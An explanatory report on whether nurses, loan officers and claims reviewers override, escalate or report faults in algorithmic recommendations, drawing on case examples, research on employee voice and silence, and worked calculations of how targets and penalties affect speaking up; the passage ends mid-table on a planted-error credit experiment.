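# Whether staff in banks, insurers and hospitals challenge algorithmic recommendations, and how targets and incentives affect it

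## What it means to challenge a model's recommendation

Banks, insurers and hospitals use statistical models to score loan applicants, forecast how much care a patient will need and warn of sudden illness. Much of this output reaches an employee as a recommendation, which here means a score, alert, forecast or proposed decision that the employee should consider before acting. These employees are frontline staff, who handle individual customers, patients or cases. They include loan officers, nurses, claims reviewers and the compliance analysts who look into suspicious payments. Their employers often present them as the check on the model, but they can serve as one only if they disagree when they have reason to and can do so without serious consequences for themselves.

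An employee reviewing a mortgage application may know a fact that the model lacks. In the United States, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures home loans, and lenders run nearly every application for that insurance through a statistical scorecard. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review, while "Refer" sends the file to a human underwriter. Suppose the scorecard returns "Accept" for a shop owner, using an income figure that the lender entered. The underwriter then reads the accounts behind that figure and sees that the shop's income has dropped by a quarter. HUD's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015), a section of its handbook for lenders, requires the lender to set the "Accept" aside and underwrite the loan by hand if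 business income has fallen by more than 20 percent or the file contains information that the scorecard cannot evaluate.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the protocol called for intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, a nurse, saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

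Hart's objection would have been valid even if the woman did have sepsis. The alert predicted sepsis, the protocol turned that prediction into an order, and following the order could have harmed her.

### Overriding, escalating, reporting and working around

Staff challenge a recommendation when they act on their disagreement with it. They can do this openly, by overriding the recommendation, escalating the case or reporting a fault in the model, or quietly, by working around the model. These acts have quite different effects, though people tend to group them together as "human oversight".

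An override is a decision to depart from the recommendation in one case. Hart's refusal and the underwriter's return to manual review are both overrides. An override takes effect immediately but applies only to that case. The next dialysis patient with low blood pressure can trigger the same alert and the same protocol, and that patient's nurse may not notice the catheter.

Escalation passes the disagreement to someone with more authority. In Hart's case this happened by luck, because a doctor was within earshot. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends a formal route. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a documented tie-breaker for disputes between a person and a system that reports high confidence, with senior management as the last resort. Escalation adds a second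 opinion from someone senior, but it takes up that person's time and settles only one case.

Staff who report a fault are challenging the model itself, rather than a single recommendation. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, had asked hospital leaders for a formal discussion before the rollout. Leaders told nurses that the device could help to detect strokes early. According to Scientific American, Beebe replied that those vital signs change late in a stroke, and that the device did not measure early signs such as slurred speech. Her objection applied to every patient who wore the device. The hospital dropped it after a pilot of about a year, saying that the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Researchers who study workplaces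 call this kind of informal, voluntary attempt to improve things "voice", and call withholding a useful concern "silence". The EDPS checklist includes a stronger version, "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault.

Banks have a separate procedure with a similar name, "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued together in April 2026, describes it as critical analysis of a model by experts who have the independence to be objective and the standing to force changes. A loan officer usually has neither, but unlike the experts, the officer has met the borrower. The guidance also treats feedback from a model's users as a source of improvement, so a loan officer who notices a fault can help improve the model by reporting it.

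Staff can also quietly work around a model instead of openly challenging it. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a magazine article about a hospital's sepsis model, describes nurses whose job was to relay the model's alerts to doctors. They learned to avoid passing alerts on at certain times of day, and to sound out whether a doctor was in the mood to hear one. These nurses were coping with impatient doctors more than disputing the model. But a nurse who thinks an alert is worthless can use the same tactic, and nobody in charge of the model will find out.

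Staff need not report a problem with the model every time they override it. A model can be sound overall and still be wrong about one shopkeeper, and HUD lists exceptions because it expected such cases. Twenty overrides for the same reason do call for a report, but someone has to notice the pattern, which is why the EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override. Workarounds never enter that record, so if a firm's staff rely on them, its log may make it look as though everyone agrees with the model.

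### When disagreement helps and when it does harm

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the employee can follow it or not, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from earlier research for these outcomes. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Employee follows | Employee overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct adherence: the bank lends to a borrower who repays | Detrimental overriding: the officer turns that borrower away |
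| **Recommendation is wrong** | Detrimental adherence: the nurse gives fluids that the patient's kidneys cannot clear | Corrective overriding: the nurse withholds them |

The senior person's decision determines which cell an escalated case belongs in. A workaround belongs in the right-hand column, although it isn't recorded. A report of a fault has no cell of its own, but if the firm acts on it, fewer later cases fall in the bottom row.

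Automation bias, which means following a wrong recommendation because a machine gave it, belongs in the lower-left cell. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that where staff accept outputs for that reason, the process is in effect automated, whoever signs the decision. But people also follow wrong recommendations for other reasons. In an earlier episode, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises from the Wall Street Journal, Beebe received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the leukaemia. She drew the blood anyway, which exposed the patient to a risk of infection, and the test came back negative. By her account, hospital rules required the test, an override needed a doctor's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. The hospital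 said the protocol was recommended, not required. This was not automation bias, because Beebe complied despite recognising the error, and training staff to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped her. Firms that attribute every missed error to automation bias will keep buying such training even where it doesn't address the cause.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a model's recommendation even where following it would give better results. The term appears in the title of a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People can find it hard to tell their own algorithm aversion from expertise. In a hypothetical case from American Nurse, a stable surgical patient has just triggered a warning. Her nurse, who has 15 years' experience, knows that the patient is anxious about going home and that her heart rate always runs a little high. The patient also looks better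 than she did. The nurse may well be right to discount the warning, but an experienced nurse could use much the same reasoning to explain away the first signs of a real decline.

More disagreement is not always better. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 5 of which are wrong. A team that follows them all makes 5 bad decisions. A second team overrides 20 and catches 4 of the 5 errors, but it also rejects 16 good recommendations, so it makes 17 bad decisions. A third team overrides only 4, of which 3 were wrong, and makes 3 bad decisions. The second team catches the most errors but also makes the most bad decisions. The override rate (the share of recommendations that staff override) is therefore not a measure of quality, and even the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that staff override) needs to be read alongside the number of good recommendations they rejected.

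Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *F* the harm from following a wrong one and *O* the harm from overriding a right one. An override lowers the expected harm when *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *O*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *O* / (*O* + *F*). If skipping the blood test for a patient who has sepsis does nine times the harm of a needless test, a nurse should be more than 90 percent sure that the alert is false before skipping it. When the recommendation is to give fluids to a patient on dialysis, *F* is large, so much weaker doubts justify a refusal.

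A lender can make two kinds of mistake, according to Tian Lu, who studies information systems at Arizona State University. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, he says it can approve someone who later defaults or reject someone who would have repaid. A default hurts the bank and appears in its accounts, while a wrongful rejection mostly hurts the applicant, and the bank never learns of the mistake because it never made the loan. Lu thinks human review is useful when it makes well-targeted corrections, not when it disagrees often.

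This is close to what researchers call appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. It is hard to observe because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions, when a person's first judgment matches the advice, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on the model. For example, a 98 percent agreement rate would not show how many files a loan officer had checked.

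### Why regulated firms keep a human reviewer

Banks, insurers and hospitals are regulated firms, which means public authorities set rules for how they operate and can inspect and penalise them. But not every model is subject to a binding rule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the April guidance to the banks it supervises in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which states that the guidance creates no enforceable standards. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI.

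One reason to keep a person in the process is that people can have information that models lack. The Federal Reserve's text describes models as simplified representations, limited by their assumptions. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that medical records leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. Lenders use the term "soft information" for relevant facts that are hard to record as data. The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), from the US agency that insures bank deposits, gives the example of a business plan that an applicant explains to a loan officer. The plan loses much of its value when passed to someone who didn't hear the explanation, while a credit score, which is hard information, is easy to store and send on.

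Another reason is that some decisions depend on ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as on likelihoods. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, argues that algorithms should not have the final say in such decisions. European data protection law also restricts some decisions that a machine makes alone, and HUD forbids lenders to accept or deny an FHA loan on the score alone.

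Firms also have less creditable reasons to add a human reviewer, who makes a weak model easier to defend and can be blamed when it fails. The EDPS warns against both uses. It considers a system that needs frequent human correction unfit for deployment, even with a reviewer in place.

### What the reviewer needs

To challenge a model's recommendation, a reviewer needs information, time and authority, and must not be penalized for using that authority. The review can still look normal from outside when any of these conditions is missing.

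To challenge a recommendation, staff need information about the case and about why the system made the recommendation. Hart had the information he needed about the patient. Beebe knew her patient too, but she couldn't see why the alert had fired, so she had little basis for disputing it. The EDPS recommends giving staff a confidence score and a plain reason with each output, but warns that a neat explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

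Staff need time to challenge a recommendation because disagreeing is usually more work than agreeing. Under HUD's rules, for example, a lender generally need not analyse the borrower's credit history after an "Accept", but an underwriter who sets the "Accept" aside must stop using the automated system and meet all the requirements of manual underwriting. Similarly, a nurse who disagrees may have to find a doctor, and a claims reviewer may have to write up reasons. One remedy on the EDPS checklist is a maximum workload for each shift.

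Reviewers need authority in practice as well as in their job description. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the usual test: the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act likewise requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's public employment service could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support. According to the EDPS, however, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

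Freedom from penalty depends on what staff believe will happen to them if they override a recommendation. UC Davis said that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care, but Beebe believed she might be disciplined and acted on that belief. National Nurses United (2024), a US nurses' union, claims a right to override AI when clinically appropriate "without the threat of discipline or discharge". This right would not cover careless overrides, but it would protect a nurse who had good grounds and turned out to be wrong. Without that protection, the safe course for the nurse is always to follow the recommendation.

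A reviewer who is able to challenge a recommendation may still have little reason to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, says that reviewers also need "fitting intentions", and that time pressure, cost limits and profit targets affect what people intend at work. A volume target, which is a goal or payment based on the number of cases an employee completes or approves, discourages disagreement because disagreeing takes time. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, had volume targets. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management put the number issued ahead of accuracy, and many went out without proper review. An adherence target rewards decisions that match the model's output, so an override counts against the employee even when it is correct.

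## Why employees speak up or stay silent

Employees kept concerns from their managers long before firms used statistical models, and researchers have studied why for more than fifty years. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the basic terms in 1970. People who object to how an organisation works can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. His definition of voice covered "any attempt at all to change" an objectionable state of affairs, including petitions to managers, appeals to a higher authority and protests meant to stir up public opinion (quoted in Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025, *Voice Echoes*).

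Later researchers extended his scheme to four responses, which *How Does Job Dissatisfaction Fuel Nurse Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* still uses to study nurses. Loyalty means waiting for things to improve, and neglect means staying but putting less care into the work. Neglect fits a claims reviewer who approves a model's output without opening the file. She hasn't looked closely enough to have a concern, so encouraging her to speak up would achieve little.

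From the 1990s, scholars of organisational behaviour gave voice a narrower meaning. *Employee voice, psychologisation and human resource management (HRM)* (Barry and Wilkinson, 2022) traces the change to a 1998 paper by Van Dyne and LePine, who defined voice as constructive challenge intended to improve things "rather than merely criticize". Elizabeth Morrison, a management scholar whose review of 158 papers is dated 2023, later excluded personal complaints as well. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, she also leaves out talk among colleagues and whistleblowing outside the firm. By her definition, a claims reviewer uses voice when she tells her manager that the model underestimates recovery times after hip surgery, but not when she tells a journalist, which Hirschman would also count as voice.

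Researchers began to study silence as a separate subject around 2000, when Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence" as a barrier to change. In *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues (2025) link that paper to acquiescent silence, in which people hold back because they see no point in speaking up. They also list three other motives for silence, which are to protect oneself, to protect colleagues or the organisation, and to keep an advantage.

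Suppose a lender's scorecard leaves out a certain kind of debt. A loan officer might say nothing because nobody answered her last report, or because the last person to complain got a bad appraisal. She might want to avoid embarrassing the colleague who tested the scorecard. Or the omission might be helping her reach her approval target, in which case she will not report it even if she has a suggestion box and is assured that she won't be punished.

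### Unspoken rules about when to speak

Many employees stay silent without weighing up whether to speak. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The researchers interviewed staff at a large corporation, ran a survey to see whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere, and then built questionnaire measures for five of them in two further studies. These five beliefs helped to predict silence even after the researchers allowed for other explanations.

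From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, lists the five. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Belief | How it could silence someone who doubts a model |
|---|---|
| The boss identifies with current practice and will take criticism personally | A loan officer knows that her manager argued for buying the scorecard |
| You need solid data or a solution before you speak | A nurse has seen three odd alerts but has no error rate |
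| Don't go over the boss's head | A claims reviewer tells only her supervisor, who has no say over the model |
| Don't embarrass the boss | An analyst keeps quiet while his manager presents the model's results to a director |
| Speaking up damages your career | An underwriter expects her overrides to come up at her appraisal |

People can hold such beliefs without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Staff may therefore stay silent even if their manager has never punished anyone, and a promise not to retaliate does little for a nurse who thinks that questioning the data scientists' work is not her place. The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up is a particular obstacle with models, because frontline staff see their own cases but rarely the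 overall error rate, so those who wait for proof will usually say nothing.

### Fear and futility have different effects

In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that the factors that increase voice, or speaking up, mostly differ from those that reduce silence. Researchers had long assumed they were the same because they treated silence as the absence of voice. The paperildraws on a psychological theory that people have one system for pursuing rewards and a separate one for avoiding threats. Sherf and colleagues argued that employees speak up to gain something and stay silent to avoid harm.

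They therefore predicted that voice would depend mainly on perceived impact, an employee's belief that speaking up will change something. (Researchers call the absence of this belief futility.) They predicted that silence would depend mainly on psychological safety, the belief that one can ask, object or admit a mistake without punishment or humiliation.

Their first study was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier research. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* reports that it drew on 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice and about 12,500 for silence. The correlation between voice and silence, after statistical correction, was only −0.15. Squaring that figure gives about 0.02, so differences in how much people speak up account for roughly 2 percent of the differences in how much they withhold. The two beliefs divided up much as the researchers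 had predicted:

| | Share of explained variation in voice | Share of explained variation in silence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived impact | 67% | 11% |
| Psychological safety | 28% | 85% |

These are shares of only the variation that the statistical model could explain. Perceived impact does not account for two-thirds of all speaking up, because people also differ for many reasons outside the model.

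Voice and silence can be only weakly correlated because an employee who either speaks up or stays silent on any one issue can do a lot of both across many issues. Suppose a nurse notices ten doubtful alerts in a month, reports five and keeps five to herself, while her colleague notices two, reports one and withholds one. The first nurse scores higher on both voice and silence. A hospital that counted only reports would consider her the more open of the two, even though she withholds five times as many concerns.

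The second study surveyed employees repeatedly over six months. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the reverse, which makes it less likely that the behaviour caused the beliefs. The study was not an experiment, however, and some other change, such as a new manager, could have affected both the beliefs and the behaviour.

If the finding holds, a bank that only reassures its staff may reduce fear without getting many more reports, because staff still expect reporting to achieve nothing. Visibly acting on reports should bring in more of them, but staff may still withhold concerns that feel dangerous to raise. Adding a formal channel may not be enough either. According to Psych Safety, Morrison's review covers research in which employees with better access to formal channels used them for helpful ideas but remained selective about raising anything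 that might disturb harmony in the group.

Employees may stay silent more often because they think speaking up is futile than because they are afraid. In *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, a column for organisational psychologists, Rosen cites evidence that apathy keeps more people quiet than fear does. Managers can easily miss this if they assume silent employees are afraid.

The main doubt about these results, which Lainidi and colleagues raise, is that the difference between voice and silence could partly reflect the questionnaires. For example, if a survey measures silence by asking whether people hold back out of fear, the wording alone will link silence to psychological safety. Most of the data are also self-reported. When the same person rates the team's psychological safety and their own silence, a bad week can make both answers more negative and the link look stronger than it is. Researchers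 can't easily avoid this, because only the employee knows what they chose not to mention. Overrides are easier to study than silence because they leave a record.

### Rank and speaking up in hospitals

Hospitals have an unusually clear hierarchy, and Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School has studied its effects there for decades. In a 2003 paper, she examined 16 cardiac surgery teams that were learning a less invasive way to operate. The study used 165 interviews with surgeons, anaesthesiologists, nurses and perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine), according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up in the Operating Room*. Teams whose members found it easier to speak up adopted the technique more successfully, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.47.

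The surgeon's behavior seemed to matter a great deal. Edmondson measured whether team leaders explained the reason for the change and played down differences in power, and this correlated at 0.70 with ease of speaking up. In one hospital, a nurse dropped a freshly harvested vein on the floor during an operation. The surgeon said nothing and harvested another. Staff across the hospital retold the story, and people learned from it how this surgeon responded to a serious mistake.

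Because she had only 16 teams, Edmondson presented her correlations as a test of plausibility. A team that talks freely may also make its leader look like a better coach. Support from senior management had no association with success, which Edmondson attributed to the independence of cardiac surgery departments. This limits how far the study applies to a bank or an insurer, because a loan officer whose targets come from head office lacks that independence.

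In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) examined rank directly. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada, 46 percent of those they contacted. The respondents who gave their profession included 100 physicians, 998 nurses and 131 respiratory therapists. Staff answered questions on a seven-point scale, such as whether people in their unit could bring up problems and tough issues.

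The results supported the researchers' predictions. Physicians felt safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists, but the gap varied between units. Part of the difference was due to "leader inclusiveness", meaning words and actions by which leaders invite and appreciate others' contributions. Where the physicians in charge did more of this, staff felt safer and rank made less difference to how safe they felt. The researchers asked only nurses and therapists to rate the physicians, because leaders may consider themselves inclusive when nobody else does. Staff who felt safer were also more engaged in improving care.

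In a talk for the Rotman School of Management, Edmondson called medical status "a pretty good predictor of psychological safety". The gap between high- and low-status staff could be wider in an ordinary hospital, because every unit in her study had already joined a programme to improve care. Her survey measured what people felt able to say but did not record what they actually said when they disagreed with a doctor.

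Rank affects how people receive an objection as well as whether anyone makes it. Weiss, Morrison and Szyld (2023), in *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe*, ran a randomised experiment in which emergency nurses and physicians evaluated a nurse who either did or did not speak up. How much they valued the nurse's contribution depended on how psychologically safe they felt. A charge nurse who fears blame may therefore be unreceptive to a colleague's doubts about an alert. According to Morrison's review, supervisors also give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often.

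*An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) covered 76 quantitative studies with 122,009 participants, nearly half of them from a single British survey of 60,602 health workers. The studies defined and measured voice and silence differently, relied heavily on self-reports at one point in time, and mostly sampled nurses. The reviewers concluded that the research did not yet give hospitals a sufficient basis for practical advice, and noted that attempts to get health workers to speak up have had disappointing results.

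Even so, the findings on rank are broadly consistent. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a review of research on nursing teams, also links rigid hierarchy and fear of punishment with less speaking up. It lists lack of feedback as well, which suggests that staff on wards, too, stay silent when they think speaking up is pointless.

### A worked decision

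A simple calculation shows how these influences combine. Suppose a nurse doubts an alert and is deciding whether to object. Let *B* be the benefit to her if someone heeds the objection, including her satisfaction at protecting the patient, and let *q* be the chance of that. Let *C* be the cost of a penalty, *r* the chance of receiving one and *E* the effort of objecting. If staying silent counts as zero, the value of speaking up is:

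*q* × *B* − *r* × *C* − *E*

The numbers below are invented. They set *B* at 10 and *C* at 40, because one bad appraisal can outweigh several small successes.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected penalty | Effort | Value of speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Chance of being heeded rises to 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| Chance of a penalty falls to 0.02 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | +1.2 |
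| Objecting takes no effort | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

At the starting point, the nurse stays silent even though she thinks the alert is wrong and would face only a 10 percent chance of a penalty for objecting. She would speak up if the chance of being heeded rose above 50 percent or the chance of a penalty fell below 5 percent. A quicker reporting form alone would not change her decision, because she would stay silent even if objecting took no effort.

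This calculation includes only what the employee expects for herself, whereas the earlier rule was about when an override reduces expected harm. A nurse can therefore expect to be worse off for making an override that is clearly right for the patient.

Targets can alter every term in this calculation. A volume target, for example, raises the effort of speaking up. If the chance of being heeded is 0.6 but a tight quota raises the effort from 1 to 3, the value of speaking up drops from +1 to −1, so the quota cancels the benefit of a better chance of being heeded.

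An adherence target adds a small but certain penalty. Suppose the hospital has cut the chance of discipline to 0.02, which makes speaking up worth +1.2 to a nurse, but each departure from the model also lowers her performance score, a loss to her of 2. Speaking up is then worth −0.8, though nobody has threatened her and her managers may believe she is free to disagree.

Managers have targets too. A team leader rated on turnaround time has a reason to dismiss objections, so employees who raise them are less likely to be heeded.

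Payment by volume can leave employees worse off when their objections succeed. For example, a loan officer who values preventing a bad loan at 10 but would lose a commission worth 12 would be 2 worse off if her objection stopped the loan. Listening to her more attentively would make her less inclined to object, because her objection would be more likely to succeed.

Employees have to estimate these chances from experience. Rosen reports that people speak up more after managers endorse their ideas and less after managers reject them, although a considerate explanation softens a rejection. Suppose an analyst has seen colleagues get a useful response to 6 of 10 reports, so she estimates the chance at 0.6. Five more reports then go unanswered. Her estimate falls to 6 in 15, or 0.4, and with the other numbers unchanged, the value of reporting falls from +1 to −1. Even if the bank fixed all five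 faults, not telling her has the same effect on her next decision as ignoring them.

Employees also learn from what happens to other people. An employee in *Breaking the silence*, a study of workplace mistreatment, described a colleague who reported verbal abuse by a supervisor. Nothing happened to the supervisor, but the colleague's performance rating fell and he missed a promotion. "After that, nobody reports anything," the employee said. One visible penalty can raise the risk a whole team expects from speaking up, much as the surgeon's restraint over the dropped vein probably lowered it. Penalties can also come from individuals rather than the firm. Nieberle and Fladerer cite research in which colleagues and managers disparaged or ostracized employees who spoke up.

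The calculation leaves out the downsides of staying silent. If the nurse expects to reproach herself, or to take the blame if the patient comes to harm, silence might be worth −3 to her, and speaking up at −2 becomes the better choice. People are also often less deliberate than the calculation implies. The unspoken rules Detert and Edmondson describe can stop someone from speaking up before they weigh the consequences.

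In the formula, raising the chance of being heeded and lowering the chance of a penalty have similar effects, at +1 and +1.2. Treating them as near-equivalent may be reasonable for a single decision. Over many decisions, the findings of Sherf and colleagues suggest that they are not good substitutes, because the chance of being heeded mainly affects how much staff say, while the chance of a penalty mainly affects how much they hold back.

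### When management bought the model

Most research on voice concerns people who criticise a colleague, a procedure or a manager's plan. Employees who criticise a model that management bought probably face the same pressures. Someone senior chose the model, may have defended its price, and may take a complaint about its accuracy as criticism of that choice. A report that a model is wrong is also nearly always a warning of harm. Nieberle and Fladerer note that warnings of harm are riskier than suggestions, because listeners become defensive and may not recognise the good intention.

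Employees may be even less likely to believe that speaking up about an algorithm will change anything. A ward manager can change a rota but usually can't change a vendor's algorithm, and a nurse may not know who can. However, UC Davis eventually dropped the BioButton, which Melissa Beebe had criticised, though her objections may not have been the reason.

Challenging a model could be easier in some ways than challenging a colleague, because a model can't take offence or retaliate. A junior employee may also find it less awkward to say that a score looks wrong than to say that a colleague is wrong. How much this helps probably depends on whether staff see the model as a tool or as their manager's decision.

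Another difference is that a reviewer's job includes disagreeing. Morrison's definition of voice covers voluntary communication, but a loan officer with a duty to check recommendations is doing her job when she overrides one. Edmondson found similarly that in the operating room, speaking up became part of doing the job adequately once the team had to learn a new technique. A formal duty could make an override feel less presumptuous, but it does not remove the quota, and it rarely extends to reporting that the model itself is faulty. The research on voluntary voice therefore fits reports of a faulty model better than routine overrides.

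Research on psychological safety and AI does not always examine whether employees object to the tools' output. In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, about 56 percent of whom used AI tools at work. Employees who felt psychologically safer were more likely to use the tools, but among users, safety did not predict how often or for how long they had used them. The survey did not measure whether anyone challenged an output. The sense of safety that might help staff object also goes with adopting the tools, which could worry a firm that relies on human checks. Enthusiastic adoption does not show that a bank's staff feel free to disagree.

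### Power, conflicting interests and collective voice

Scholars of labour relations object to the whole approach of research on employee voice, which they say concentrates on individual feelings and friendly managers and neglects the power employers hold over employees. Barry and Wilkinson argue that this research assumes what is good for the firm is good for the worker, and rarely covers unions, labour markets or the law. An employee who can't afford to lose her job may have to stay silent, however approachable her manager is.

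They also show how far the narrower view has spread. They found 87 papers on employee voice in four leading human resources journals between 2000 and 2020, 17 of them published up to 2010 and 70 afterwards. They classed one of the earlier papers as purely organisational behaviour, compared with 20 of the later ones. Definitions from Van Dyne, LePine and Morrison appeared in one of the earlier papers and 28 of the later ones. They sorted the papers by judgement, but the shift is too large to be explained by that or by the growth in the number of papers.

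The criticism is especially relevant to targets, because a target can set the employee's interests against the firm's or the customer's. If a loan officer's commission puts her interests in conflict with her bank's, a warmer manager won't resolve that. An insurer may also gain when its model wrongly denies care, so a claims reviewer who reports the fault helps patients at her employer's expense. According to Psych Safety, Morrison herself calls such "ethical voice" the field's most significant blind spot. Researchers have tended to equate helping others with helping the organisation, and the standard questionnaires don't ask about misconduct, so their results explain little about why people stayed silent at firms such as Wells Fargo.

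Excluding personal complaints loses information too. A nurse who complains that constant alerts make her shifts unbearable may also be the first to tell the hospital that most of the alerts are false.

Morrison partly concedes the labour-relations critique, though she defends her definition. A narrow definition does make voice easier to measure, and the findings on fear and futility don't depend on employers and employees sharing every interest. But the definition leaves out how employees can improve their odds by acting together. If twenty nurses sign a letter about a faulty alert, management will find it harder to single one out or to ignore them all. In the worked example, if the chance of being heeded were 0.6 and the chance of a penalty 0.02, the value of speaking up would rise from −2 to +4.2. A union can also negotiate protection before any dispute arises, as National Nurses United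 seeks to do with its right to override. Collective action suits recurring faults, because organising takes time. A nurse who has only minutes to decide whether to follow an alert still decides alone, although an earlier union agreement may have lowered her risk.

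## How to tell whether staff catch wrong recommendations

A firm can count overrides from its own records, so the override rate is the figure it is most likely to show its board or regulator. But two teams with the same override rate can have opposite effects. In the invented example below, a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each team overrides 60.

| | Team A | Team B | No reviewer |
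|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 54 | 0 |
| Bad decisions in total | 60 | 148 | 100 |

Both teams would report an override rate of 6 percent, but Team A would make 40 fewer bad decisions than the model alone, and Team B would make 48 more.

The two teams differ in their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, which is 50 percent for Team A and 6 percent for Team B. Team B could have done as well by overriding 60 recommendations at random, because a random 6 percent of all recommendations will include, on average, 6 percent of the wrong ones. If a team's catch rate is no higher than its override rate, its members are probably not telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The firm also needs the false override rate, the share of right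 recommendations that staff override, which is 10 in 900 (about 1 percent) for Team A and 54 in 900 (6 percent) for Team B.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, cites work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker that applies the theory to human oversight. It separates how well people can distinguish right from wrong recommendations from how readily they object. The usual measure of the ability to distinguish them is

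*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Team A scores about 2.3 and Team B scores 0. Now suppose the firm gives Team A an adherence target, and its members start to object only when they feel certain. They make 24 overrides, 23 of them correct. Their catch rate has dropped from 50 to 23 percent, but *d′* is still about 2.3. They can spot errors as well as before and have become less willing to act on them, so a course on spotting errors would not bring the lost catches back.

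A firm can easily calculate how often staff catch wrong recommendations once it knows which ones were wrong. Finding that out is hard, and each method can give misleading results.

### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct method is to make some recommendations wrong on purpose. A bank can mix files with these wrong recommendations into an underwriter's ordinary queue, count how many the underwriter overrides, and withdraw the rest before they affect a customer.

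*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with planted errors, run for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The 8,860 participants were UK adults from an online panel, not loan officers. Each judged five of an algorithm's credit decisions while imagining themselves as the applicant, and earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful rejections. In one wrongful rejection, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and rejected someone with an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not consider an income of £280,000.

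The researchers also gave randomly chosen groups different explanations of each decision. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages for past applicants. The fullest covered only the factors the algorithm used, but added each factor's weight and the algorithm's exact rule.

| Decision | Judged correctly with the simplest explanation | Judged correctly with the fullest explanation |
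|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 96% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 94% |
| Rejection based on false data | 92% | 92% |
| Rejection based on one factor alone | 77% | 59% |
| Rejection that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 31% |

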